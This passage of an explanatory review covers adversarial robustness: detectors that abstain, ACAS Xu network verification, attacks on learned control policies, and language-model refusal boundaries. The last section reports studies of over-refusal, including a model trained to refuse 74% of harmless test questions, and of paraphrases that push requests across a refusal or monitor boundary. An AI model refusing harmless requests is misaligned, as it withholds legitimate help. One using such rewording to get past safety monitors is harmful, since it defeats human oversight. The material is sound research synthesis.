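| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 2.8% | 6.5% | 14.0% | 97–97.5% |

Detection rates are high throughout, but the ordinary VGG16 rejects almost everything at a budget of 0.5. Adversarial training reduces these false alarms by about two-thirds because it moves the boundary away from more of the images. Abstention therefore works best on networks that already have wide margins. If the detector's own attack is reliable, every unaltered image it accepts is one that an attacker couldn't have flipped within the budget. The detector helps with the remaining images, where attacks lead to a refusal instead of a wrong answer.

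On SortNet, the researchers also compared their rule with one that rejects an image if its certified radius is below the budget. At a budget of 0.5, that rule rejected 86.0% of unaltered images, while theirs rejected 58.5%. But the certified radius is the gap divided by K, so the two conditions are mathematically the same. The difference probably comes from how the two calculations set K, not from the new argument.

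For ordinary networks, the proof covers only some of the detected attacks. On the ordinary VGG16, it covered 63% to 83% of successful attacks, depending on the budget. Checking whether the proof covers a particular attack requires the original image, which a deployed system doesn't have.

The method also works poorly against ℓ∞ attacks. For perturbations of up to 2/255, a quarter of the usual CIFAR-10 limit, the researchers' other detector rejected 90.5% of unaltered images. The simpler detector is also slow for driving, where a system has tens of milliseconds, according to the paper. It took 0.19 seconds per ImageNet image on one graphics card, though this was about 20 times faster than a detector based on randomised smoothing.

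### Is detection easier than classification?

Refusing an altered image sounds easier than labelling it correctly. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that the advantage is limited. Suppose a detector accepts an original image and labels it correctly. For every altered version within ε, it either gives the correct label or refuses. Tramèr uses this detector to build a classifier that withstands changes of up to ε/2 without refusing:

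1. Run the detector on the received image. If it gives a label, use that label.
2. If it refuses, search within ε/2 of the received image for any image that the detector accepts, and use the label of that image.

The search always finds an image, because the original is within ε/2 of the input and the detector accepts it. Any image it finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from the original, so the detector must have labelled it correctly.

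This search takes too much computation to run on a deep network, so the classifier can't be used in practice. Tramèr argues that the result still matters because a shortage of training data, rather than computing power, seems to limit robustness, and the construction needs no extra data. A claim that a detector reaches a given robust accuracy at 8/255 should therefore be about as surprising as a claim that a classifier reaches the same accuracy at 4/255.

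By this standard, 12 of 14 published detectors implied classifiers far better than any known at the time. One CIFAR-10 detector reported 75% robust accuracy at an ℓ₂ budget of 2.9. That implies a classifier with 75% robust accuracy at 1.45, where the best known classifier reached 30%. Another detector was reported to work on handwritten digits at a budget larger than the average distance to the nearest digit of another class, so an attacker could often replace one digit with another. Tramèr's main explanation is that most of the researchers had tested only fixed attacks that were not designed to evade the detector.

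The proof still allows abstention to double the largest perturbation that a system withstands. Suppose two classes lie at 0 and 2 on a line. A boundary at 1 protects both against shifts of less than 1. If the system answers only very close to 0 and 2 and abstains in between, an attacker has to shift an input by almost 2 to get a wrong answer. The best proven results that Tramèr compares show the same factor of two. One classifier had a certified accuracy of 39% at 4/255, and a detector reached 37% at 8/255.

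The high detection rates from October 2026 are consistent with Tramèr's theorem. Tramèr counts refusing an unaltered image as an error, so a detector that refuses 92.7% of unaltered images has a robust accuracy of at most 7.3%, however many attacks it catches.

### Attacks on the zone itself

An attacker who knows that a system abstains on ambiguous inputs can look for inputs that it misclassifies without abstaining. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner bypassed ten detection methods and concluded that supposed differences between adversarial and natural images weren't inherent to adversarial examples.

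The October 2026 detectors rely on distance instead of such differences. The researchers tested them against an attacker who looked for the most confident wrong answer within the budget. On ImageNet at a budget of 0.3, this attacker changed the label of 33.6% of images, compared with 14.3% for a standard attack. Only 2.8% of all attempts also got past the simpler detector, and 0.9% got past the other. On CIFAR-10, no attempt succeeded.

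These are good results, but the attacker didn't directly search for images on which the detector's own attack fails. The detector's attack takes only ten gradient steps, so it might miss a nearby boundary. An attacker who exceeds the budget can also move an input right through the zone, and the proof doesn't cover this.

Other attackers may want the system to abstain. In the linear example with a budget of 1, the input (3, 1) has a score of 8, which the attacker can lower to 3. The label is still correct, but the system now abstains because the gap is below 5. An attacker could block a legitimate user's face scan or stop a delivery robot this way. A wider abstention zone makes such attacks easier, so it helps only if refusals do less harm than wrong answers.

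One reply is that a system can record each abstention and raise an alarm if they become frequent, whereas a confident wrong answer may go unnoticed. But the fallback also needs enough capacity. If a platform checks a million harmless images a day and abstains on 2.8% of them, its reviewers have 28,000 images to look at each day even without an attack. An attacker who adds thousands more can delay the review of all of them. Chow's rule assumes a fixed penalty for abstaining, but here that penalty rises with the length of the queue.

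### When no default is safe

The October 2026 paper suggests human review for rejected uploads, a second security check for rejected face scans and a safe stop for vehicles. A stop may be reasonable in a car park, but on a motorway it can cause a collision. Abstaining there is itself an action, and the system has to compare its risks with those of the alternatives.

In the earlier braking example, hitting an obstacle costs 1,000 and a needless stop costs 10. Suppose the car can also slow down gently, at an average cost of 5 whether or not there is an obstacle. It should then continue if the chance of an obstacle is below 0.5%, slow down between 0.5% and 50%, and brake hard above 50%. If slowing down costs more than 9.9, it is never the best choice, because the better of braking and continuing never has a higher expected cost than that. Their expected costs are equal, at 9.9 each, when the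 chance of an obstacle is about 1%.

If a needless hard stop costs 100, as in the earlier heavy-traffic case, the expected cost at the tie rises to about 91. Slowing down is then worthwhile if it costs less than 91, so a gentle fallback can be most valuable when stopping is dangerous. Slowing down may also cost more in traffic, so designers have to estimate both costs.

A useful fallback for a moving car should leave other manoeuvres possible while the car gathers more information. It could stay in its lane, slow gradually and compare the next few frames with another sensor. Aircraft designers can prepare a backup table of advice, but a car on a busy road meets far more varied situations. At 100 km/h, a car also covers about 28 metres for every second it waits. During Uber's one-second delay before emergency braking, the system in effect abstained, and its default was to keep driving.

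## What has been shown for aircraft advisories and learned control policies?

ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, picks one of five advisories every second. It can't abstain, because flying straight on when a collision is coming is also a choice. "Clear of conflict" means the aircraft doesn't need to turn. "Weak left" and "weak right" order a turn of 1.5 degrees per second, and "strong left" and "strong right" order 3 degrees per second. The system's input is only seven numbers, so researchers have been able to study its decision boundaries much more thoroughly than those of image classifiers.

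### How 45 networks replaced a table

The seven numbers are the distance to the other aircraft (the "intruder"), its direction, its heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they are at the same altitude, and the previous advisory. Engineers divided the ranges of these numbers into a grid and computed a score for each advisory at every grid point. The system chooses the advisory with the lowest score. The resulting table takes up more than 2 GB. A current flight management computer has 512 MB of memory, according to *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026).

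Developers therefore trained neural networks to reproduce the table. They used nine values for the time and five for the previous advisory, and trained one network for each of the 45 combinations. Each network takes the other five numbers as input and has 300 ReLU units in six layers. Together the networks need less than 3 MB.

Engineers can check every entry in a table, and a fixed rule covers the cases in between. A network computes its own answer for every input, so the border between "strong left" and "strong right" may run somewhere nobody has checked. Earlier versions of the system had gone through 1.5 million simulated encounters, but Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) point out in *Reluplex* that no number of simulations can rule out a wrong advisory between the tested inputs.

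### Searching the on-off states

Reluplex is a program that can prove that a network obeys such rules. It relies on each ReLU unit being either on, passing its input through, or off, giving zero. Once every unit's state is fixed, the network is a linear formula, and standard methods can quickly check whether any input breaks a rule.

For example, suppose a network has one input x between 0 and 4 and two units, u = max(0, x − 1) and v = max(0, 3 − x). We want to prove that u + v never falls below 1.5. Interval bound propagation can't do this, because each unit on its own can be zero. But there are only four combinations of states:

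- If both are on, u + v = 2.
- If only v is on, x is at most 1 and the sum is 3 − x, which is at least 2.
- If only u is on, x is at least 3 and the sum is x − 1, which is at least 2.
- Both can't be off, because x would have to be at most 1 and at least 3.

With 300 units, the number of combinations has 91 digits, so Reluplex searches for an input that breaks the rule without listing them all. During the search, it temporarily allows a unit's output not to match its input, and repairs these mismatches one by one. It splits the problem into an "on" case and an "off" case only after repairing the same unit five times. It also calculates the range of values each unit can receive, which often shows whether the unit is on or off. Katz and colleagues often found that splitting on about 10% of the units was enough to determine the states of all the others. The rule is false if the search finds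 an input that breaks it, and proved if the search rules out every case.

The table shows the results for seven of the ten rules they tested.

| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| If the intruder is distant and much slower, the cost of "clear of conflict" stays below a set limit | Proved for 41 networks, no answer for 4 |
| In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" is never the worst option | Proved for 1 network, false for 35 |
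| If the intruder is directly ahead, the advisory is never "clear of conflict" (two versions) | Each proved for 42 networks |
| If the intruder is near and approaching from the left, the advisory is "strong right" | Proved for the 1 network tested |
| If vertical separation is large, the advisory is never a strong turn | No answer for the 1 network tested |
| If vertical separation is large and the last advisory was "weak left", the next is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | False for the 1 network tested |

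Reluplex also proved the other three rules, each for a single network. The developers accepted the 35 failures because the networks tend strongly to repeat the previous advisory, even when the intruder is far away. The last failure in the table was a real error, in which the network disagreed with the original lookup table. The developers had seen the same problem in simulations and planned to retrain the network.

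Katz and colleagues also measured margins around five inputs to one network. For three of them, no change of up to 0.1 in the ℓ∞ norm could alter the advisory. For the other two, the nearest decision boundary was between 0.025 and 0.05 away. Proof time rose steeply with the size of the change allowed, from 6 seconds at 0.01 to about four hours at 0.1 for one input. Reluplex used floating-point arithmetic, so its proofs were not guaranteed to be free of rounding errors.

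### From points to regions

Five inputs are a tiny sample, but a rule for the whole input space can't require nearby inputs always to get the same advisory, because inputs on opposite sides of a correct decision boundary should get different ones. In *DeepSafe*, Gopinath, Katz and colleagues (2017) therefore looked for regions in which the advisory should not change.

They took about 2.7 million inputs with known correct advisories and grouped them by similarity. They kept splitting any group that contained more than one advisory until every group had only one. This produced 7,100 groups with at least two members. They then used Reluplex to check the 40 densest groups, allowing 12 hours for each.

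Reluplex proved that no wrong advisory was possible in 18 of these regions. In another nine it ruled out some wrong advisories but ran out of time on the rest, and in three it reached no result. It found wrong advisories in six. Gopinath and colleagues don't give an outcome for the remaining four.

Each proof covers only a small central part of its group's region. The researchers measured the groups with the ℓ₂ norm, which Reluplex can't handle, so they ran the proofs with the ℓ₁ norm, the sum of the absolute changes. With five inputs, the points within a given ℓ₁ distance of a centre fill only about 5% of the volume within the same ℓ₂ distance.

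The networks' developers then said that a realistic counterexample should have the same heading and speeds as nearby inputs. With this restriction, four of the six regions still had counterexamples. In some, the network's advisory was a strong left turn instead of a strong right one. The experts agreed that these were errors, but described them as small-range or border cases that were not very interesting or important.

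That view is reasonable for a single decision, because the value gap is small near a correct border, so choosing the wrong advisory there does little harm. But ACAS Xu makes a new decision every second, and the effect of each one depends on where the earlier ones have taken the aircraft.

### When the aircraft moves

Closed-loop verification checks the network and the aircraft's movement together. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) applied it to the 45 networks under conditions that favoured the system, with perfect sensors, an aircraft that obeyed every advisory immediately, and an intruder that flew straight at a constant speed. They counted a near mid-air collision whenever the aircraft were less than 500 feet apart at the same altitude.

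Their program works backwards from the collisions. For each group of collision states, it calculates where the aircraft must have been a second earlier. It then runs the networks on those positions, rounded to a grid, to see whether they would have given the advisory that leads to the collision. It repeats this until no earlier state fits or the intruder is outside the system's range of 60,760 feet, about 11.5 miles. If it reaches a state outside that range, it replays the encounter from there with the original networks and no rounding.

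The first search usually found a real failure in under a minute. Bak and Tran describe four encounters in detail.

| Own speed | Intruder's speed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 96 mph | 759 mph | The system ordered a right turn as soon as the intruder was in range, but the aircraft still collided |
| 78 mph | 750 mph | The aircraft was already clear of the intruder's path, and the system turned it back into that path |
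| 657 mph | 817 mph | The system kept ordering right turns in the last few seconds, when stopping the turn would probably have avoided the collision |
| 76 mph | 266 mph | The advisory switched from "weak left" to "strong right" shortly before the collision |

Checks on single decisions can miss all of these failures. A rule such as "turn if the intruder is directly ahead" doesn't require the turn to be in a useful direction, and it doesn't constrain the next 50 advisories. In the first encounter, the system ordered a turn immediately. Bak and Tran suggest extending its range or adding a "do not turn" advisory. But the slow aircraft flew nearly 8,000 feet in the 56 seconds after the first order to turn, so a better series of advisories could probably have kept it 500 feet from the intruder. In the second encounter, the intruder came from behind, and the aircraft would not have collided without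 the system.

The fourth failure probably comes from how the network receives angles. An intruder directly behind the aircraft has a direction of −180 or +180 degrees. If it moves slightly from one side to the other, the input jumps by 360 degrees although the situation has hardly changed. This is a case of equivalent inputs falling on different sides of a border. Christensen and colleagues suggest giving the network the sine and cosine of the angle, which don't jump.

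Random testing would rarely have found these problems. Bak and Tran ran 100 batches of 1.5 million simulations with the aircraft at the same altitude and found an average of about 17 collisions per batch. When the aircraft started at different altitudes, the average was only 0.07. None of those collisions involved an ownship speed above 234 mph, whereas the backward search found one at 657 mph.

The search also proved the system safe when the aircraft's own speed is between 682 and 818 mph, but only for a version that rounds its inputs. The failures occurred in an early prototype, and some of the speed combinations involved must be rare. Bak and Tran didn't test the original table, so it is unclear how many failures come from the networks and how many from the policy the networks copied.

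Closed-loop proofs had succeeded before on simpler systems. In *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian and Kochenderfer (2019) call rules like those tested with Reluplex "only sanity checks". They built two open-source systems inspired by ACAS X, one that orders turns and one that orders climbs and descents. For the system that orders turns, they fixed the aircraft's speed at 136 mph and the intruder's at 126 mph. They divided the possible situations into 74 million cells, found every advisory the networks could give in each cell, and traced all possible movements forward. The two aircraft always stayed at least 1,046 feet apart.

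This proof failed when the turn rates varied slightly. Retraining the networks to give warnings more readily made the proof hold again for variations of up to 0.2 degrees per second, but also produced more alerts. A position error of 5% was harder to deal with. In many cells the system could then order either "strong left" or "strong right", so it might keep reversing until the aircraft collided. The vertical system had a similar problem when pilots reacted three seconds late, and a rule against repeated reversals solved it without moving the decision boundaries.

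### Safety nets

In August 2026, Christensen and colleagues published a way to make a network agree with its table at every grid point. They run the trained network on every grid point and store the correct advisory wherever the network is wrong. In flight, the system rounds the situation to the nearest grid point and uses the stored advisory if there is one, or the network if there isn't. The combination of network and stored advisories is called a safety net.

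They tested this on versions of Julian and Kochenderfer's two systems. The networks were right on 99.65% of grid points for the horizontal system and 97.77% for the vertical one. Including the exceptions, the systems took up about 5 MB and 234 MB, which would fit on current aircraft computers.

Christensen and colleagues compare these sizes with the 4 GB or more that a fuller version of ACAS X would need. The simplified systems' score tables are much smaller, at 40.6 MB and 1.22 GB. A safety net also discards the scores and keeps only the best advisory at each grid point. A plain list of those advisories, at one byte per point, would take about 2 MB for the horizontal system and 36 MB for the vertical one. Tighter packing could shrink the vertical safety net to an estimated 21 MB, but so far the method hasn't saved memory on these small systems. It may do better on the full systems, whose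 grids are far larger.

The system is guaranteed to follow the table at every grid point. This removes copying errors but doesn't show that the table prevents collisions. An earlier kind of safety net, from 2021, came with a proof of agreement across whole boxes of inputs, including between grid points, but only for one altitude case and fixed speeds.

### Policies that receive false observations

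ACAS Xu's networks copy a policy that engineers had already computed. In reinforcement learning, a system learns its own policy by trying actions and receiving rewards. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, define a *state-adversarial Markov decision process* to describe attacks on such a policy. In each step:

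1. The world is in a true state s.
2. An adversary replaces it with a false observation ŝ from a set B(s), such as all observations within ε of s.
3. The policy chooses an action based on ŝ.
4. The reward and the next state depend on that action and the true state s.

For example, a navigation system may receive a position that is two metres off and steer the car into a wall.

An attacker of this kind can make a predictable policy worse than guessing. Suppose a policy should go left in one situation and right in another, and the attacker can swap the two observations. A policy that is perfect without the attack is then always wrong, while a random choice is right half the time. Zhang and colleagues prove that the best defence may have to be random, and that sometimes no single policy is best in every state, because improving the worst case in one state can make it worse in another.

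Adversarial training often fails for learned control policies. A classifier can learn from an altered image and its original label, but a learning agent has no such labels and must discover good actions from its own experience. If an attacker makes the agent act badly during training, it collects mostly bad experience and may never learn the task. Earlier researchers had found that agents struggled to adapt to attacks during training.

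Zhang and colleagues instead let the agent learn from true observations and add a penalty if a false one would change its action. For a system that picks the action with the highest estimated value Q, the penalty in each state is

penalty = max( largest value of [ Q(ŝ, a) − Q(ŝ, a*) ], −c )

Here a* is the best action for the true observation, the maximum is over all other actions a and all allowed observations ŝ, and c is a small positive number. If c is 1 and a* leads by only 0.2 at the worst allowed observation, the penalty is −0.2, and training can reduce it until the lead reaches 1. This pushes the decision boundary out of the set of allowed observations, as similar penalties do for classifiers. For continuous actions, such as the force on a robot's joint, the penalty is based on how much the action changes.

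The table shows average rewards for three simulated walking robots, without an attack and under the most damaging of five attacks. In the adversarial training shown here, the researchers attacked half of the training steps.

| Robot | Ordinary training: no attack / attack | Adversarial training: no attack / attack | With penalty: no attack / attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,168 / 734 | 174 / 42 | 3,523 / 1,403 |
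| Walker2d | 4,620 / 914 | −11 / −12 | 4,912 / 2,468 |
| Humanoid | 5,271 / 884 | 234 / 98 | 6,624 / 6,074 |

The penalty helped in all three tasks and didn't reduce normal performance. But under attack, Hopper still lost 60% of its reward and Walker2d about half. Training results vary a lot between runs, so the researchers trained at least 15 agents for each task. Most of those trained with the penalty were more robust.

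Two of the five attacks were new. An older attack reduced the ordinary Walker2d policy's reward only from 4,620 to 4,589, which made the policy look almost immune, but one of the new attacks reduced the reward to 914.

In the video game Pong, changing each pixel by at most one brightness step lowered an ordinary agent's score from a perfect 21 to the worst possible score, −21. An agent given adversarial training still scored −21 under attack, and its normal score dropped to 10. An agent trained with the penalty kept its 21 points under the same attack. The penalty was less effective in the game RoadRunner, where the score fell from about 34,000 to 20,400.

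The penalty applies equally to every change of action, regardless of the value gap, so it also discourages harmless switches between two equally good routes. A penalty that depended on the value gap might restrict the policy less, provided the estimated values were reliable.

### How errors compound

A wrong action does more harm if the system can't recover. Suppose a task lasts 100 steps, each step earns one point, and an attacker has a 1% chance of causing a wrong action at each step. If the first wrong action ends the task, the system earns about 63 points on average. If each wrong action loses only the points for that step and the next four, the system earns at least 95 on average, even though the margins are the same in both cases.

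Zhang and colleagues prove a limit on the total loss. Let D be the most that a false observation can change the probability of any set of actions, in any state. Then

loss ≤ 2 × [ 1 + γ/(1 − γ)² ] × R × D

where R is the largest possible reward or penalty in one step. The discount factor γ sets how much future rewards count, with a reward one step later counting γ times as much. A common value is 0.99, which corresponds to looking about 100 steps ahead. The squared term is then about 10,000, because there are about 100 steps at which an action can go wrong, and each error can affect about 100 later steps.

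With γ = 0.99, the limit is about 19,800 × R × D. But the total reward always lies between −100R and +100R, so no loss can exceed 200R, and the limit is useful only if D is below about 1%. Real losses can be much smaller than this limit because many tasks allow recovery. The theorem is useful mainly for showing why keeping action probabilities stable is a sensible aim for training.

A Lipschitz constant can provide a limit on D. In *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness*, Pedley, Etheridge and colleagues (2025) show that if a policy computes its probabilities with a softmax, and its scores have a Lipschitz constant of at most L, then a change of size ε gives

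D ≤ ¼ × L × ε

Combining this with the previous formula gives a certified limit on the loss over a whole task, whereas the Lipschitz certificates for classifiers cover only one decision. However, the limit is very conservative. With γ = 0.99 and L = 1, it is useful only for budgets below about 0.04.

Pedley and colleagues use this limit to study pruning, which sets some of a network's weights to zero. They estimate L by computing a measure of the weights in each layer and multiplying the results. Removing a weight can't increase any of these measures, so pruning can't make the certified limit worse.

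The paper's title claims more than this proof shows, because the network's true sensitivity can still rise. Take a layer that computes x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂. It stretches any change in its input by a factor of √2 ≈ 1.41. If we remove x₂ from the second output, the layer computes x₁ + x₂ and x₁, and can stretch a change by a factor of up to 1.62. Pedley's estimate for the layer falls from 2 to 1.73, so the guarantee improves even though the layer has become more sensitive to some changes.

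Pruning also removes things the policy has learned, so normal performance may drop. In tests on three simulated robots, Pedley and colleagues found that removing a moderate share of the weights worked best, raising certified robustness by up to 25% while keeping at least 95% of normal performance. Further training after pruning can enlarge the remaining weights and make the certified limit worse again. Pedley and colleagues also combined pruning with Zhang's penalty to show that pruning can complement existing defences.

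## How does the boundary between answering and refusing work in language models?

A language model can answer a request or refuse it. Developers train models to refuse some requests, such as those for help making weapons, and often add a separate monitor that can block a request or a response. Most models generate text partly at random, so the same request may get an answer on one try and a refusal on the next. The decision boundary is then the set of requests that the model refuses half the time.

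A request can be on the wrong side of this boundary in two ways. If a harmful request is on the "answer" side, the model gives harmful help. A request written to cause this is called a jailbreak. If a harmless request is on the "refuse" side, the model refuses it unnecessarily, which is called over-refusal. Moving the whole boundary makes one error rarer and the other more common.

### Distance without a natural budget

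If the perturbation budget for an image is small enough, the correct label stays the same. Text has no comparable budget. "How do I get back into my email account?" and "How do I get into my wife's email account?" differ by only two words, but only the first clearly deserves an answer. Someone could also ask the first question in a long, polite letter that shares hardly any words with it. A good boundary has to separate the two short questions and keep the letter on the same side as the first question.

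Researchers often measure distance with an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. This lets them state a budget, but the budget is only as good as the embedding, which may well put the two email questions close together.

People also disagree about where the boundary should be. *Safety for Whom?* (López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a civics tutor and a public-sector assistant built on the same model. Each may need its own boundary within politics, so that it answers factual questions about an election but refuses to write targeted manipulation. The paper calls where to put this boundary "a normative deployment choice, not objective ground truth". Rates of over-refusal and harmful answers depend on whose policy the evaluators apply, whereas a stop sign has the same correct label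 whoever owns the car.

### Looking for the boundary inside the model

A language model represents a prompt internally as a long list of numbers, called a hidden state. In *Understanding and Mitigating Overrefusal in LLMs*, Pan, Tong and colleagues (2025) compared the hidden states for harmful prompts, ordinary harmless prompts, and over-refused prompts, which are harmless but which models tend to refuse. They plotted the states using principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of points varies most, and kept only two directions. The three kinds of prompt formed separate clusters, and the over-refused prompts often lay near the border between the other two.

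They then used the hidden states to find more over-refused prompts, with a method called RASS:

1. A language model writes harmful prompts in seven languages and rewrites each one into five that sound alarming but are harmless.
2. For each language, the researchers take 120 rewritten prompts that several models refuse, and calculate the average direction from harmful prompts to these.
3. For every other rewritten prompt, they calculate the direction from its harmful original, and select the prompts whose direction is most similar to the average.

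Two of the models refused one of the resulting prompts, which asks for a humorous picture of a politician that respects the person's rights. LLaMA2 7B, an older open model, refused 61% of the selected English prompts but only 6% of the pool they came from. The difference was much smaller for some other models, such as Baichuan2 13B, which refused 1.6% of the selected prompts and 0.3% of the pool.

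Training on the selected prompts helped only a little. It lowered LLaMA2's refusal rate on the new test set from 32.6% to 31.8%, while training on randomly chosen prompts lowered it to 32.3%. For Qwen2.5, the rate fell from 25.4% to 23.9%, compared with 24.7% for random prompts. These tests used only harmless prompts, so a model that had become more willing to answer everything would also have scored better.

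RASS selects prompts by direction, not by distance from the boundary. The main evidence that the selected prompts are near the boundary is the two-dimensional plot, which can be misleading. Suppose a hidden state has three coordinates, and the model refuses when x₁ + 100x₃ is positive. If x₁ and x₂ typically vary by 10 and x₃ by only 0.1, the plot shows only x₁ and x₂. A prompt at (3, 0, 0) then appears to be 3 units from the boundary, but lowering x₃ by just over 0.03 changes the decision without moving the point in the plot. Tanay and Griffin's tilted boundaries show the same effect.

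The plot also can't show which rewordings an attacker could use, because an attacker changes words, not hidden states. Pan and colleagues took the hidden states at the end of the prompt, just before the model responds, so the clusters may partly reflect a refusal the model is about to give. They acknowledge that their method assumes a straight boundary, which may not hold for every kind of safety decision.

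### Refusing one paraphrase and answering another

Another way to study the boundary is to reword a request and see whether the decision changes. Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025), in *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, built ParaGuard, a collection of 10,724 prompts, to do this. They took 2,000 prompts from existing tests of over-refusal and had five paraphrases written for each. Automatic filters kept a paraphrase if its embedding was similar enough to the original's, its wording was different enough, and its estimated risk was in a middle range.

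For each prompt that a model refused, they found the five most similar prompts that it had accepted, and calculated a confusion score for each of the five pairs. The score combines three differences:

confusion = 0.4 × difference in word embeddings + 0.1 × difference in word probabilities + 0.5 × difference in perplexity

Perplexity measures how poorly the model predicts a text as a whole. The refused prompt's confusion index is the average over the five pairs. The *confusion rate* is the share of refused prompts with an index of at least 0.75, and the *confusion depth* is the standard deviation of the index.

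| Model | Prompts refused | Average confusion index | Confusion rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 62.2% | 0.749 | 50.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 4.65% | 0.737 | 40.9% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 4.66% | 0.670 | 0.4% |
| o3 | 8.15% | 0.743 | 29.7% |

Mistral refused 499 prompts and Qwen refused 500, yet their confusion rates differ by a factor of about 100. Anonto and colleagues conclude that a model's refusal rate doesn't show how consistent its refusals are. That is surely right in principle, but these two models differ less than their confusion rates suggest. Their average indices differ by only about 10%, but the cut-off of 0.75 is just above Mistral's average and far above Qwen's, so a different cut-off would give a very different ratio. With confusion depths of 0.038 and 0.034, a bell curve would put 37% of Mistral's refusals and 1% of Qwen's above the cut-off, close to the reported rates.

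It is also unclear whether the index measures inconsistency. It rises when a refused prompt and its accepted neighbours look more different to the model, but that difference could justify treating them differently. If a model refuses every version of a request, the nearest accepted prompts are about something else, which tends to raise the index. A more direct test would count how often a model answers some paraphrases of a request and refuses others.

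Some of the refusals may not be errors. The researchers designed the filters to keep prompts of moderate risk, and no person checked that each one was harmless. They also identified refusals by phrases such as "sorry" and "can't", which can appear in helpful answers.

### How much rewording it takes

In *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks*, Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026) work out mathematically when a paraphrase can change a decision. Their theory involves two models. An embedding model measures how far a paraphrase moves from the original meaning, and the attacker's budget limits this distance. A second model makes the decision, using a linear score computed from its own representation of the text. The attacker looks for paraphrases that are close to the original by the first model's measure but change the second model's score a lot.

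Let γ be the distance of the score from zero, where the decision changes, and let √Σ be the most that the score can change per unit of meaning. The smallest budget that allows a flip is then

smallest budget = γ ÷ √Σ

This is the linear distance formula from the first section, with meaning in place of pixel values.

Suppose an attacker can change a text's tone and its sentence length, which the embedding model represents as independent. One step in tone changes the meaning by 1 and the score by 0.5. One step in sentence length changes the meaning by only 0.1 but the score by 0.4, which is 4 per unit of meaning. The best combination of the two changes the score by √(0.5² + 4²) ≈ 4.03 per unit of meaning, so the attacker can flip the decision on a text with a score of 2 by changing its meaning by about 0.5. If a step in sentence length also changed the meaning by 1, the attacker would have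 to change the meaning by 3.1. The text is vulnerable mainly because sentence length affects the deciding model's score but barely changes the meaning as measured by the embedding model.

The formula treats both models as linear near the original text. It also treats wording as continuously variable, so the best combination of tone and length may not correspond to any real sentence. A search through a limited number of paraphrases, on the other hand, may miss one that changes the decision.

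Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari apply the theory to FinBERT, which classifies the sentiment of financial sentences, rather than to refusals. The theory should carry over most easily to monitors that use a linear score. But even a correct guarantee would cover only paraphrases with close embeddings. The guarantee could also be harmful if two requests have close embeddings but only one should be answered, as with the digit classifiers that still labelled an image a 3 after it had become a 5.

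### Training on both sides of the boundary

Refusal training can easily shift the boundary so far that the model refuses harmless requests. López-Ávila and colleagues used self-distillation, in which a model learns from its own responses, to train Qwen3-8B to refuse requests for political manipulation. They gave the model each harmful request with an instruction to refuse, checked the refusal with a second model, and then trained the first model to give that refusal without the instruction.

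On a single attempt, the model failed to produce a usable refusal for 20% of the requests. Discarding those 20% would probably remove some of the most informative examples. Repeated attempts with stronger instructions reduced the failures to 0.2%.

After this training, the model refused 85% of harmful political requests, up from 9%. Unsafe responses in three broader, non-political tests fell from 26% to 0.1%. But refusals also rose from 2% to 74% on XSTest, a set of 250 harmless questions that resemble harmful ones, apparently because the model had learned to refuse anything that sounded risky.

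To correct this, the researchers turned harmful training requests into matched pairs on the same topic, one the model should refuse and one it should answer. In one comparison, they added about 5,000 of the harmless versions to the training data. For these, training penalised any change from the original model's word probabilities, so the model responded roughly as before. The table shows the results on 1,539 new pairs.

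| Training data | Harmless versions refused | Harmful versions refused |
|---|---|---|
| Without the added harmless versions | 32.9% | 91.9% |
| With the added harmless versions | 4.2% | 87.7% |

The change prevented 443 needless refusals and let through 64 more harmful requests. If harmful and harmless requests were equally common, the change would be worthwhile as long as answering a harmful request was less than about seven times as bad as refusing a harmless one. Harmless requests are usually far more common, which strengthens the case for the change.

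These results cover one topic and mostly one model. The same program generated the training and test pairs, so requests that people write might be harder. The model that checked the training responses also judged refusals in the test, so the trained model may have learned some of that judge's mistakes.

The source of the harmless answers also mattered. In one comparison, when the researchers replaced another model's answers with the target model's own, over-refusal on XSTest fell from 15.2% to 5.2%, although unsafe responses rose slightly.

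In *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) also trained on examples from both sides of the boundary, but without strictly matched pairs. Their dataset, Less is Safer, has only 2,400 examples, half harmful and half alarming but harmless. To choose the harmful half, they used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's hidden states into many separate features, some with a recognisable meaning such as "biological weapons". They picked prompts that covered as many safety-related features as possible for their length.

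The harmless half comes from a search for harmless prompts that a safety model wrongly flags. One model rewrites a harmless prompt to make it sound riskier, and the safety model classifies the result. If the safety model flags it, a third model judges whether it is really harmful. The program keeps prompts that are flagged but judged harmless, and revises the rest. This is similar to adversarial training, except that the search is for harmless inputs on the "refuse" side of the boundary.

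The table compares the dataset with two larger ones. Each cell gives the average result over several tests, first for a Llama 3.1 model and then for Qwen3.5-9B.

| Training data | Examples | Unsafe responses to harmful requests | Refusals of harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less is Safer | 2,400 | 4.4% / 9.7% | 27.7% / 15.9% |
| WildJailbreak | 262,000 | 10.8% / 10.1% | 28.5% / 28.5% |
| TRIDENT-Edge | 19,000 | 2.0% / 2.8% | 49.2% / 40.3% |

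The small dataset did better than WildJailbreak on both errors. TRIDENT-Edge, which contains only harmful requests, led to fewer unsafe responses but far more needless refusals. Li and colleagues rank their dataset first because their overall score gives both errors equal weight. A developer who worries mainly about harmful answers might prefer TRIDENT-Edge. Even in the best result in the last column, the model refused about one in six harmless prompts, though these prompts were chosen because they are easy to mistake for harmful ones.

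### A boundary drawn from written rules

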